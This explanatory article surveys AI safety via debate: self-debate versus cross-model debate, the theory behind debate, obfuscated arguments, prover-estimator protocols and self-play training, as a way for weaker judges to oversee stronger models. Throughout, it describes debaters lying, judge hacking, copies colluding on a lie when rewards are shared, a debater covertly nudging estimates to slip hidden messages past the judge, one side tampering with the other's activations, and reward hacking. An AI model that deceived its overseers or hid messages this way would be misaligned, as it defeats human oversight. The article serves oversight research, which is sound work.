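# Can a single AI model arguing both sides of a debate reveal the truth?

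## What does it mean for one model to argue both sides?

In AI safety research, debate is a proposed method for checking an AI system's work when a person could not reliably judge it alone. One debater argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides who is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. In most experiments since then, both debaters have been the same language model, run twice with instructions to take opposite sides. This is called a self-debate, to distinguish it from a cross-model debate between two differently trained models.

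Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the set of methods that let a weaker supervisor check the work of a more capable AI system.

### Why some answers are hard to check

A calculator can check an AI's arithmetic and a proof checker can check its formal proofs, but much other AI work has no such easy test. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in the social sciences. The agent makes many choices about data and method, each with several options that look reasonable. Its instructions also leave out some of the rules that matter, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing whichever is most surprising. If the agent broke that rule, a reader of the finished paper might see only the one statistic.

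Even where tests exist, they can reassure people who ought to keep looking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six small Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the researchers planted a defect in the agent's code that the automatic checks didn't catch. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they still failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect, against 5.8 where they missed it. Most participants described their Python as intermediate, and the self-described advanced programmers did better, so the miss rate may not carry over to professional code review. The confidence is more troubling, because a reviewer who feels sure has little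 reason to look again.

### What a judge can go on

The simplest way to get a verdict is to ask the judge the question without offering any help. Researchers call this direct question-answering and use it as a baseline to test whether a debate improves judges' answers.

In consultancy, the usual comparison condition for debate, the judge hears one model argue for one answer with no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that anyone who has asked a chatbot a question and then pressed it on the reply has been in roughly this position. Experimenters have often assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which probably makes consultancy easier for debate to beat, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). In open consultancy, the model chooses the answer, which is closer to how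 people use these systems. In double consultancy, the judge reads two one-sided cases that don't respond to each other.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, arrange such comparisons in four steps, each giving the judge model more information. First, the judge tries to solve the problem itself, which mostly shows how hard the problem is. Second, it sees a stronger model's answer without any argument and marks it correct or incorrect. Third, it also reads that model's defence of the answer. Fourth, it also reads an opponent's argument. If the judge marks answers more accurately in the fourth step than in the third, the opponent is the likely reason.

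In some debates, each debater gets one of two rival answers to defend. In others, a proposer offers an answer and a critic assesses or attacks it.

### A short debate about a bug

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that takes a year and reports whether it is a leap year. The model writes one line of code that returns "yes" when the year is divisible by 4 but not by 100. The judge, who is not a programmer, has to decide whether this program contains a bug.

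The proposer claims that the function is correct because leap years come every four years, except for century years such as 1900, and the code handles both cases. The critic objects that the function returns "no" for 2000, because 2000 is divisible by 100, even though that year had a 29 February. The proposer replies that century years are not leap years, so "no" is the right output.

By now the two sides disagree about only one fact, which can be checked in an old calendar. The year 2000 did have a 29 February, because century years divisible by 400 are leap years, so the judge rules for the critic.

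The judge reached that verdict without reading the whole program or knowing the full leap-year rule. Li and colleagues describe the hope that debaters will zoom in on a flaw, step by step, until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge. Code suits this method well because a critic can provide a counterexample, an input on which the program fails. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' programming tasks did this.

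A false objection can look as convincing as a true one. The critic could have falsely claimed that the function also fails on 1900, and a judge who never checked the calendar couldn't tell. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by being right.

### Four arrangements that share a name

People use the phrase "one model arguing both sides" for quite different set-ups. It is useful to compare them by whether the two sides share weights, memory or a reward. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they contain both its knowledge and its mistakes. Memory here means the text the model can read as it writes. The reward is the score that training uses to change the weights.

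| Arrangement | Weights | Memory | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply listing pros and cons | Shared | Shared: one continuous text | No separate reward for either side |
| Two copies with separate prompts | Shared | Public transcript shared; instructions and private reasoning separate | None: the prompts set opposite goals, but the weights stay fixed |
| One set of weights trained by self-play | Shared, and both roles change them | Public transcript shared; instructions and private reasoning separate | Opposed |
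| Two different models | Separate | Public transcript shared; instructions and private reasoning separate | None in a single debate; opposed if researchers train both to win |

When a chatbot lists pros and cons, it writes the case against with the case for already in view, and no outcome depends on which case is stronger. A self-debate differs because each side has its own instructions and can reason where the other cannot read. Using a second copy of the model does not by itself add any ability. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) contains a short proof that one conversation can reproduce the output of several agents running on the same model, provided that each step uses the same instructions, the same visible text and the same source of randomness.

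*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used two separately prompted copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters. One received a true statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, and the other received a false one. Each had three turns of at most 100 words. In every round they wrote at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. The researchers required each debater to keep to a consistent line of argument because they worried that two copies of a model trained to be truthful would otherwise drift toward a position both could accept and end up arguing the same view.

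*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) uses the term "context independence" for a reviewer in a fresh session that has not read the conversation that produced the work. Separate prompts give the two sides of a debate this kind of independence. Song distinguishes it from model independence, where the reviewer is a different model. Two sides argued by one model still share the same training data, weights and systematic biases.

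Self-play means training one model by having copies of it compete. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a single Gemini model this way on mathematics problems. The model sometimes played the proposer, who wrote a solution, and sometimes the critic, who attacked it. Neither role could read the other's private reasoning. A weaker model, whose weights stayed fixed, judged each exchange eight times, and each player's reward was its share of the votes. If six votes went to the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Because the two rewards always add up to one, the game is in effect zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Results from both roles adjusted the same weights, so the model learned to write solutions and to attack them at the same time. One practical reason for using a single set of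 weights is that two sets would have doubled the memory needed.

Two different models share no weights, but Song warns that even models from different developers may have learned from much the same data and may make the same mistakes. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had models of several strengths debate one another, including GPT-3.5 and three of Google's, to rate how persuasive each model was and test whether more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judges. Those ratings don't show whether a judge learns more when a model debates a different model than when it debates a copy of itself.

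### Reaching a verdict and training a model

A debate can be used simply to decide whether to accept an existing answer, with the judge's decision settling the matter. Each answer needs a new debate, and the debate succeeds if the judge is right more often with it than without it.

The 2018 proposal was to train a model through debate, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Over many debates, the model should learn to give opening answers that survive attack. After that, Irving and colleagues write, "we do not need to run the debate", although the model could still rehearse one privately to strengthen its answer. When the judge is also a model, this training is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

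In their 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues tracked how often the proposer's final answer matched a reference answer that wasn't used in training. They also tracked the judge's accuracy, because a judge that starts out accurate can become less so as the model learns what the judge will accept. High accuracy at the start of training is therefore weak evidence that the judge will still be accurate at the end.

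Much of the experimental work runs debates between models without training them on the outcome. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that this is a proxy, because in theory debate guarantees accurate supervision only once training has taught the debaters to play optimally. Elasky and colleagues take an intermediate approach, measuring how accurate the verdicts are as labels that could later be used as rewards, but not training any model on them.

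### Group discussion is something else

A separate line of research also uses the word debate, usually as "multi-agent debate". In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several instances of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own until they agreed. Many later versions choose the final answer by majority vote. The instances are not assigned sides to defend, and there is no outside judge.

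In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked how much of the benefit comes from discussion. A single copy of a small model (Qwen2.5-7B) averaged 72.1% accuracy over seven benchmarks. Five copies averaged 73.8% with the best form of discussion and 76.9% with a plain vote on their initial answers and no discussion. They also offer a mathematical explanation, in which a copy that simply adds the other copies' answers it sees to its own tally of evidence has the same expected belief in the right answer from round to round.

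This isn't evidence against debate before a judge. Copies that pool their answers gain mainly from averaging out random errors, while a critic assigned to find faults can catch ones that averaging would leave in place, at least when it is able to detect them.

### Facts or leanings

The difficulty with self-debate lies in that condition. In the leap-year debate, the outcome depended on the critic bringing up the year 2000. If the model wrote the bug through carelessness but has the full rule in its weights, a second copy told to look for faults has a fair chance of finding the bug, and the judge learns something true that the first answer left out. But if the model has the rule wrong and treats no century year as a leap year, the critic, which runs on the same weights, will probably pass over 2000 and complain about something harmless. The judge will then approve a broken function after what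 looked like a proper challenge. This is a shared error, a mistake that copies of a model tend to make together and so fail to correct in each other.

A model's beliefs can also tilt a debate in which both sides know the relevant facts. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. When one model argues both sides, the judge may therefore hear a stronger case for whatever the model already believed, and decide accordingly. The central question is whether such a debate brings out facts the judge needs or only the model's own leanings.

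## Why might argument between opponents favour the truth?

In the leap-year debate, one true fact about the year 2000 was enough to defeat a false claim about a whole program. The case for debate rests on the hope that this is typical. A debater defending a false claim has to protect every part of it, while the opponent needs to find only one weak point. Irving and colleagues built a game around that asymmetry in 2018. They assumed that an opponent who knows a claim is false can find the weak point, and much of the theory since then has dealt with cases where the opponent can't.

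### The rules and the central claim

Both debaters see the question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which debater said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum because rewarding both debaters whenever they seemed honest could let them agree on a lie.

The original rules don't assign sides. A debater may defend any answer, including the one its opponent has just given. Irving and colleagues saw this as an advantage because no player has the job of fooling the judge. Many later experiments do assign sides. Carro and colleagues, for example, gave one copy of their model a false statement to defend. Assigning a liar is still a reasonable test, because if an honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the winning strategy, and a model trained to play well should adopt it.

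The argument for debate depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose this is true and one debater habitually lies. The opponent can learn to refute the lies, so the liar starts losing and would do better to tell the truth. Lying therefore cannot be part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only its own. At equilibrium, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can and look for whatever the other has missed.

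This argument describes the equilibrium of the debate game, which training might not reach. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, so that when one starts lying again, it wins for a while. They also conceded that they had no solid argument about debaters who are only close to the equilibrium, and real models will at best be close.

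### One path through the tree

The judge of a debate should not stop it just because the answer seems obvious, since the next reply may reverse it. Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which now makes Alaska the obvious choice. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

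A complete answer would cover beaches, temperatures and every other destination, with the objections to each point and the replies. These form a tree too large for anyone to read, and the debate follows a single path through it. That path can stand in for the rest because each debater chose its moves to win. If Alice had a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where the best first move depends on all the ways the game might continue. One game between two strong players is still evidence about that move, and a novice can count the score at the end.

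Two conventions keep the debate to a single line of argument. First, a debater who switches answers loses. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Second, a debater who exposes one false statement wins, even if they ignore everything else their opponent said. Human judges may find this second convention strange. In competitive debating, speakers lose marks for every argument they fail to answer. And if Bob makes one moving point and one misleading point, a judge may still side with him after Alice has refuted the misleading one.

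Debate works less well for arguments that add up many weak clues, because refuting one clue out of ten proves little. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each clue, so that an opponent can attack a weak clue only if the debater who offered it overstated it. They wanted experiments before trusting this approach, since people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

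### Counting the primes up to 16

A debate about a long calculation can also follow a single path through it. Irving and colleagues give counting prime numbers as one example, and a small case shows every step.

There are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice says there are seven. The judge can add and can test whether one small number is prime, but doesn't have time to count them all. Alice has to say how many of her seven primes are in each half of the range. Her opponent, Bob, picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and Alice splits that count the same way.

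| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 4 in 1–8 and 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9 to 16 | 2 in 9–12 and 1 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9 to 12 | 1 in 9–10 and 1 in 11–12 | 0 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9 to 10 | 9 is prime and 10 is not | Neither is prime | 9 |

Alice now has to maintain that 9 is prime. The judge divides 9 by 3 and rules for Bob.

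Alice would have lost wherever she hid the extra prime. Her counts for the two halves must add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one of those counts is false, and after four halvings the false count covers a single number. If she had said six and split it honestly, Bob would have ended at a true statement whichever ranges he disputed. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about the primes up to a billion takes about 30 rounds.

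The judge has an easy job in this game, but Bob must know the true count in each half to tell which half is wrong. Finding those counts is simple for numbers up to 16. For numbers 200 binary digits long, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite needs around 2<sup>100</sup> steps, which is far beyond any computer, so a real Bob would have to guess.

### Why DEBATE = PSPACE is only an analogy

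Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues apply it to debate by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then ask which questions the algorithm can settle as the number of statements in the debate increases.

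If it hears none, it can settle only the questions it can solve by itself, a class called P. If one debater may offer a single statement, it can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, as with a completed sudoku. That class is NP. With two statements, Alice speaks and Bob replies, and Alice wins if she can say something to which Bob has no good answer. In symbols, the answer to the question is yes when

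∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question, x is Alice's statement, y is Bob's reply and H is the judge. The formula means that there is some x such that, for every y, the judge accepts.

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front of the formula. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can handle all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because a textbook theorem already turns every PSPACE problem into a formula of this kind. PSPACE includes counting primes and perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Such a calculation may take exponentially many steps, but the debate repeatedly halves the calculation, so the judge sees only a short series of midpoints.

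A judge who can check only answers to NP problems with one debater can settle much harder questions with two, but Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is an algorithm that never makes a mistake rather than a person.

People tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. A debate may also depend on premises that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters might narrow the dispute to one inference whose form the judge can check without understanding the terms. Experiments, rather than theorems about polynomial-time algorithms, are needed to show whether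 people can do that reliably.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The 2018 paper's main experiment used pictures, because the language models of the time could not hold a proper debate. The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, using only six non-black pixels. The debaters could see the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels, three each. A search program, rather than a trained model, chose each pixel after playing out 10,000 possible continuations against the judge.

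The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels. When debaters chose the pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

Those results depended on the liar naming a false digit at the start. Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the liar named nothing and won if the judge picked any wrong digit. The honest side then won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. A liar who has claimed that a 5 is an 8 must keep making it look like an 8, while an uncommitted liar can switch to whichever wrong digit the honest side's pixels suggest. Commitment helped the honest side even though the scoring favoured the committed liar, who won if any of the nine false digits worked on an image.

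The experiment shows that an honest player can have an advantage in at least one such game. But the setting favoured honesty, because the liar could choose which real pixels to reveal but couldn't invent any. A judge reading written arguments has no such protection. The experiment also had no consultancy condition, so the results can't separate the value of an opponent from the value of letting a well-informed player choose the pixels.

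Most of the successful lies claimed that another digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this happened because players could reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest player could not show the judge a black gap where an 8 would have had a line. The kinds of evidence a debate permits can therefore favour one side, even when everything the judge sees is true.

### Flaws that neither side can find

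*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on trials of the game with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed the meaning of words between rounds, and the researchers kept adding rules to stop them. One rule, cross-examination, lets a debater question a saved copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the argument continued, so a debater who uses an ambiguous word has to settle its meaning in advance or risk a contradiction.

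None of the rules dealt with obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that contained a fatal error, with no sign of where it was. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error. The honest one could say only that each step had a small chance of being false.

Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how a debater can make an argument whose flaw her opponent can't locate. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false. She then asserts that A is true, and that if A is true then F is true. Together these assertions imply F, and since F is false, one of them must be false. If A is true, it's the second, and if A is false, it's the first. Bob knows that F is false, but he can't tell which assertion to attack because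 he can't tell whether A is true.

Alice can defend either assertion by splitting it again in the same way. After ten splits there are 1,024 small statements, and exactly one of them is false. A judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Bob won the prime-counting game because he knew at every round which half was wrong, but here he has to guess ten times in a row.

The judge can't solve this by distrusting all long arguments, because an honest debater may also need a thousand steps that all have to hold, and a dishonest opponent can object that there is surely an error somewhere. Checking a single step will rarely show the judge which argument is honest, since every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the dishonest one.

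Factoring is a more concrete example. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that a very large number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal what divides it. Alice can still claim that the number has no prime factor below some value X, and none above X either. To know which claim is false, Bob would have to factor the number, which is so hard that encryption systems rely on that difficulty. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work, because Bob could explain to the judge that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. The physics arguments worried them more. An expert may reject such an argument because of an intuition built up over hundreds of problems, and be unable to explain that intuition to a layperson. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in these arguments, so it is hard to say how often the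 problem would arise in practice.

Barnes and Christiano argue that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a much smaller class than PSPACE. Roughly, MA contains the questions for which one prover could write out a full proof and a judge could check it in polynomial time, with some help from random choices. This is a kind of single-prover proof, which checks one untrusted model's claim without an honest opponent. By this measure, a second debater doesn't let a judge settle more questions, though it could still save the judge a great deal of work.

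### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) set out to design a debate in which the honest side never needs much more computing power than the task itself requires, even against a dishonest side with unlimited computing power. They also wanted the amount of human judgement to stay fixed as the task grows.

In the basic protocol, Alice writes out her entire reasoning in steps that a person could check one at a time. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. Alice can't hide a flaw in a part of the argument she hasn't revealed, because she has written out all of it, and Bob can find the flaw by checking each step in turn.

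Human opinions vary, so the researchers extended the protocol to uncertain judgements. Suppose a model is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out any study with a clear flaw. Alice estimates that three-quarters of people would call one study flawed. The protocol draws a yes or no at random, with a three-quarters chance of yes, and the debate moves on. If Bob disputes the estimate, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to three-quarters.

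Small errors in many such estimates could add up to a wrong conclusion. To rule this out, the theorem assumes a limit, K, on how sensitive the conclusion is. If no judgement's probability moves by more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer moves by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgements needed then grows with K<sup>2</sup> and not with the length of the task. Even with K equal to 1, the constants in the published protocol require roughly 20 million samples of human opinion for the disputed step. These constants are there to make the proof work and are not a plan for a real debate. The researchers also checked a version of the theorem, with slightly different constants, using the proof checker Lean.

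Alice has to do most of the work, because she must produce a complete argument that a person could follow. For a large piece of software, that would mean documenting how and why every part works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up post on the same model of debate, explains that this could be impossible in practice, because a model may have learned shortcuts that give it the answer in a few steps, while the version that people can check is as long as all of the model's training data.

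Obfuscated arguments return if Alice argues in her own shortcuts and expands only the step that Bob disputes, because Bob has to choose a step before he can see what it contains. Alice can give a set of answers of which exactly one is wrong. If neither debater knows which, Bob has to have all of them expanded, so expanding only disputed steps no longer reduces the work.

### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

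*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what Bob has to do. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now states how likely each smaller claim is to be true instead of having to pick out the false one. Alice must then choose a claim where his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until the last round, when human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. In each round, Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she is not, by an amount that depends on the size of the error.

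Suppose Alice offers ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she divides that claim in the same way, he is off by about one point. She earns almost nothing, although Bob never found the flaw. Under the older rules, he would have lost the debate because he didn't know which claim was false.

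Code review works similarly. A reviewer of a long, tangled function may not be able to point to a bug, but can say that bugs are likely and ask for tests. If the programmer can't supply convincing tests, the reviewer has good reason to reject the code even without having found a bug.

An honest Alice also needs protection, because a dishonest Bob could express doubt about everything. If she knows the right answers, she can keep choosing the claim where his estimate is furthest from the truth. Eventually his estimates must contradict one another or the human judge. The rewards grow each round, so her gain at that point outweighs anything she lost earlier.

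This works only if her argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability with a number, ρ (rho). If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion that rests on them has at most a probability ρε of changing. Suppose two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. The claim fails if a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. A 25% chance of error in each favourable study could therefore make the claim certain to fail, so ρ = 4, however many studies there are. In a proof with 100 steps that must all hold, a 1% chance of error in each step could make the proof certain to fail if no two errors ever occurred together, so ρ = 100.

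Under these rules, Bob can therefore defeat a proof or other delicate argument, even a correct one, by doubting every step a little. The researchers accept this for the sake of safety, because the protocol provides no way to distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones and so rejects both. Alice needs only one stable argument for a true answer, but for some questions she may not have one. For mathematical claims, the researchers suggest handing the proof to a checker such as Lean and using debate for the rest.

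The result's practical value is less clear. The theorem shows that Bob has a good strategy that needs only moderately more computing power than Alice's. But the proof constructs that strategy by repeatedly testing Bob's estimates against the correct answers, which nobody would have in a real case, so it does not show that training would find the strategy. The bound on Bob's computing power also grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims in each round, so that number has to stay low. The guarantee covers only average rewards, so the judge may still get individual questions wrong. An earlier version defined stability in a way that made the main result incorrect, and three researchers who have since joined as authors found and fixed the error.

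### How little the judge has to read

Even a debate that reaches the right answer may be useless if the judge has to read all of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore measure debates by their "debate query complexity", the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, for the honest side to be able to win every time.

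Any calculation on a computer is made up of gates, elementary operations that turn two bits into one. Suppose a calculation uses 1,024 gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob either accepts the result or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. Naming a gate takes ten bits, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. The judge reads those ten bits, the output Alice gave for that gate, and the gate's two inputs, which makes 13 bits in all. In general, for a calculation with s gates, the judge reads at most log<sub>2</sub>(s) + 3 bits.

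The same method works on the judge's own reasoning. In a debate with many rounds, Alice can also write out the calculation that the judge would have made after reading the whole transcript, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that for every problem in PSPACE, and in a slightly larger class called PSPACE/poly, the judge needs to read a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. This number can be reduced almost no further for a question whose answer can depend on any of its bits, even if the judge may choose at random what to read.

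In the paper's example, the researchers estimate that a question a million bits long requires reading only around 20 bits, however complex the problem. That estimate seems too low. Twenty is the logarithm of the question's length, which is roughly the minimum, but their formula depends on the size of the calculation. A calculation with a trillion gates would require reading up to 43 bits. That is still very little, so the point about efficiency holds.

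Those bits would be less useful to a human judge than to an algorithm. A person who sees one step of an unfamiliar argument may need pages of context to understand it, and the theorem's count excludes that context. The theorem also relies again on the 2018 assumption that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and debates between actual language models among their open questions.

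### What a correct verdict leaves open

All of these protocols are designed to produce the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win with any of several honest arguments, and that its choice among them may convey something besides the verdict. Suppose the debate is about whether a bridge is safe, and it is in fact unsafe. The winning side could choose evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, even though nobody has asked about the cause or is checking what the judge comes to believe about it.

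They measure this freedom using the 2023 protocol for uncertain judgements, in which Alice estimates a probability at each step. Bob's own estimates come from samples and are never exact, so he has to tolerate small differences. Alice can therefore nudge all her estimates slightly up to convey one message or slightly down to convey another. With K equal to 1, Bob objects only to differences of a third of a percentage point or more. The theorem covers nudges of up to about 0.04 points, which change Alice's chance of winning by less than 1.5 points.

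No single step reveals the message, but the effect accumulates. The information about the message in the judge's transcript grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the nudge, until it reaches a fixed share of everything there was to learn. With nudges this small, reaching that share takes something like millions of steps. The result also requires steps with uncertain outcomes, since Alice has no room to nudge a step that is almost certain. In an ordinary-language debate, a debater can slant a case in much cruder ways, such as through the order of the evidence and the choice of words, which the theorem doesn't measure.

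Holland and colleagues partly address this problem by letting Bob challenge a consistent drift over many steps as well as a large error in one. Under their assumptions, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, and an Alice whose nudges are large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to examine 256 steps together to catch nudges of 0.04 points, and four times as many to catch nudges half that size. The rule addresses only this way of slanting a debate, and it uses some of the judge's time that the earlier protocols saved.

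## Can one model do the work of two rivals?

Debate favours the truth only if a liar's opponent can find the lie and gains by exposing it. That opponent can be a copy of the same model. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed training a single set of weights in both roles, partly because copies of the same model are evenly matched.

### Evenly matched debaters

If Alice were much stronger than Bob, she might tell lies he can't refute, as in the prime-counting game if Bob couldn't count the primes. Researchers who pair two different models have to measure each one's strength and keep the two equally strong as training changes them. With shared weights, most of what the model learns in one role should also be available in the other.

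Self-play also raises the difficulty gradually. An untrained debater only has to beat another untrained debater, and its opponent improves whenever it does. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested self-play outside debate by training one language model to play both sides of noughts and crosses, a small poker game and a negotiation game. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, trained only on the games, but its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training against a fixed opponent, either Mistral or Gemini, worked less well.

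That compares one model with two, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using a single model, because the fixed opponents never improved. Two different models that both kept learning might have done as well. The rules of each game also determined the winner, so no player had to convince a judge.

Two copies of a model are equally capable, but both can miss the same flaw in an argument. One side may also have the harder job, because a model might be better at inventing a plausible false argument than at finding the error in one. Using the same model for both sides wouldn't correct that imbalance.

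Speaking order can also give one side an advantage. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the honest player won 81.5% of the six-pixel games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first, if the liar didn't have to name a digit. When the liar had to commit to a digit, the gap shrank to three points, 90.4% against 87.4%.

Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies. The debaters can write at the same time, as they did in Carro and colleagues' experiment, although this may make the game harder to learn. They can hold two debates with the order reversed, which doubles the judge's reading. Or the judge can give the disadvantaged side a head start, like the 6.5 extra points the second player receives in Go. A head start requires the judge to give scores instead of just naming a winner, and it isn't obvious how to ask a person for them.

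### Sharing activations

Go players see the whole board but not each other's thoughts. Irving and colleagues suggested letting debaters see each other's activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it reads and writes. Unlike weights, activations change with the text the model is processing. Each debater would receive the other's activations from earlier turns as extra input, so that the two "become one agent competing against itself".

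Suppose the proposer in the leap-year debate knows that 2000 was a leap year and tells the judge that it wasn't. That knowledge has presumably left a trace in its activations, which the critic can now read. Both run on the same weights, so a given pattern of activations should represent much the same thing in each. Two different models would first need a way to translate between their activations. Irving and colleagues expected shared activations to make deliberate lies trivial to discover.

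Refuting a lie is harder than detecting it, because the judge sees only what the debaters say. Accusing the proposer of lying gives the judge no evidence, since a dishonest critic could say the same about an honest proposer. The critic still has to bring up evidence, such as the calendar. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater knows which step is false, so reading the other's activations wouldn't locate it. If the proposer believes its own mistake, the critic wouldn't find a lie in its activations either.

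Training could also teach Alice to tamper with Bob instead of answering him. Networks learn by backpropagation, which starts from a score and works backwards through the calculation to find how a small change in each number would have changed the result. If this process ran from Bob's turn back into Alice's activations, it could find changes to them that would make Bob argue badly, and Alice would learn to make those changes. Irving and colleagues therefore want training to treat activations from earlier turns as fixed inputs, so that no gradient passes from one side to the other.

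This blocks only the direct route. Training still reinforces whatever Alice did in the debates she won, so it could slowly favour activations that happen to confuse Bob, or lies that leave little trace for him to read. In their 2026 training run, Kenton and colleagues did the opposite, hiding each role's private reasoning from the other.

### Opposed rewards, not different weights

The 2018 equilibrium argument doesn't depend on whether the debaters share weights. It requires opposed rewards and debaters skilled enough to expose a lie to the judge. Using two different models wouldn't help if they shared a reward, or if one of them exploited a software flaw to make both always win, a risk that Irving and colleagues point out.

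They take encouragement from AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. But AlphaZero also searches through many possible continuations, which lets it find moves it would miss using its weights alone. A language model may lack this advantage.

When a single model plays both sides, the training method has to keep their rewards apart. After each debate, it makes the winner's text more likely and the loser's text less likely. Let R be the proposer's reward, so that the critic's is −R, and let g(text) be the change to the weights that would make a piece of text more likely. The total change is proportional to

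R × g(proposer's text) − R × g(critic's text)

Both terms adjust the same weights and can interfere with each other, but they don't generally cancel, because each side wrote a different text under different instructions.

They do cancel if the same text is scored for both sides. Nie, Luo and colleagues proved this in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) for a common training method that compares each reply's reward with the average reward of a group of replies. In their games, a single reply contained a strategy for each of two players. Scoring that reply once for each player gives R × g(reply) − R × g(reply), which is zero, so the model learns nothing about strategy from the rewards.

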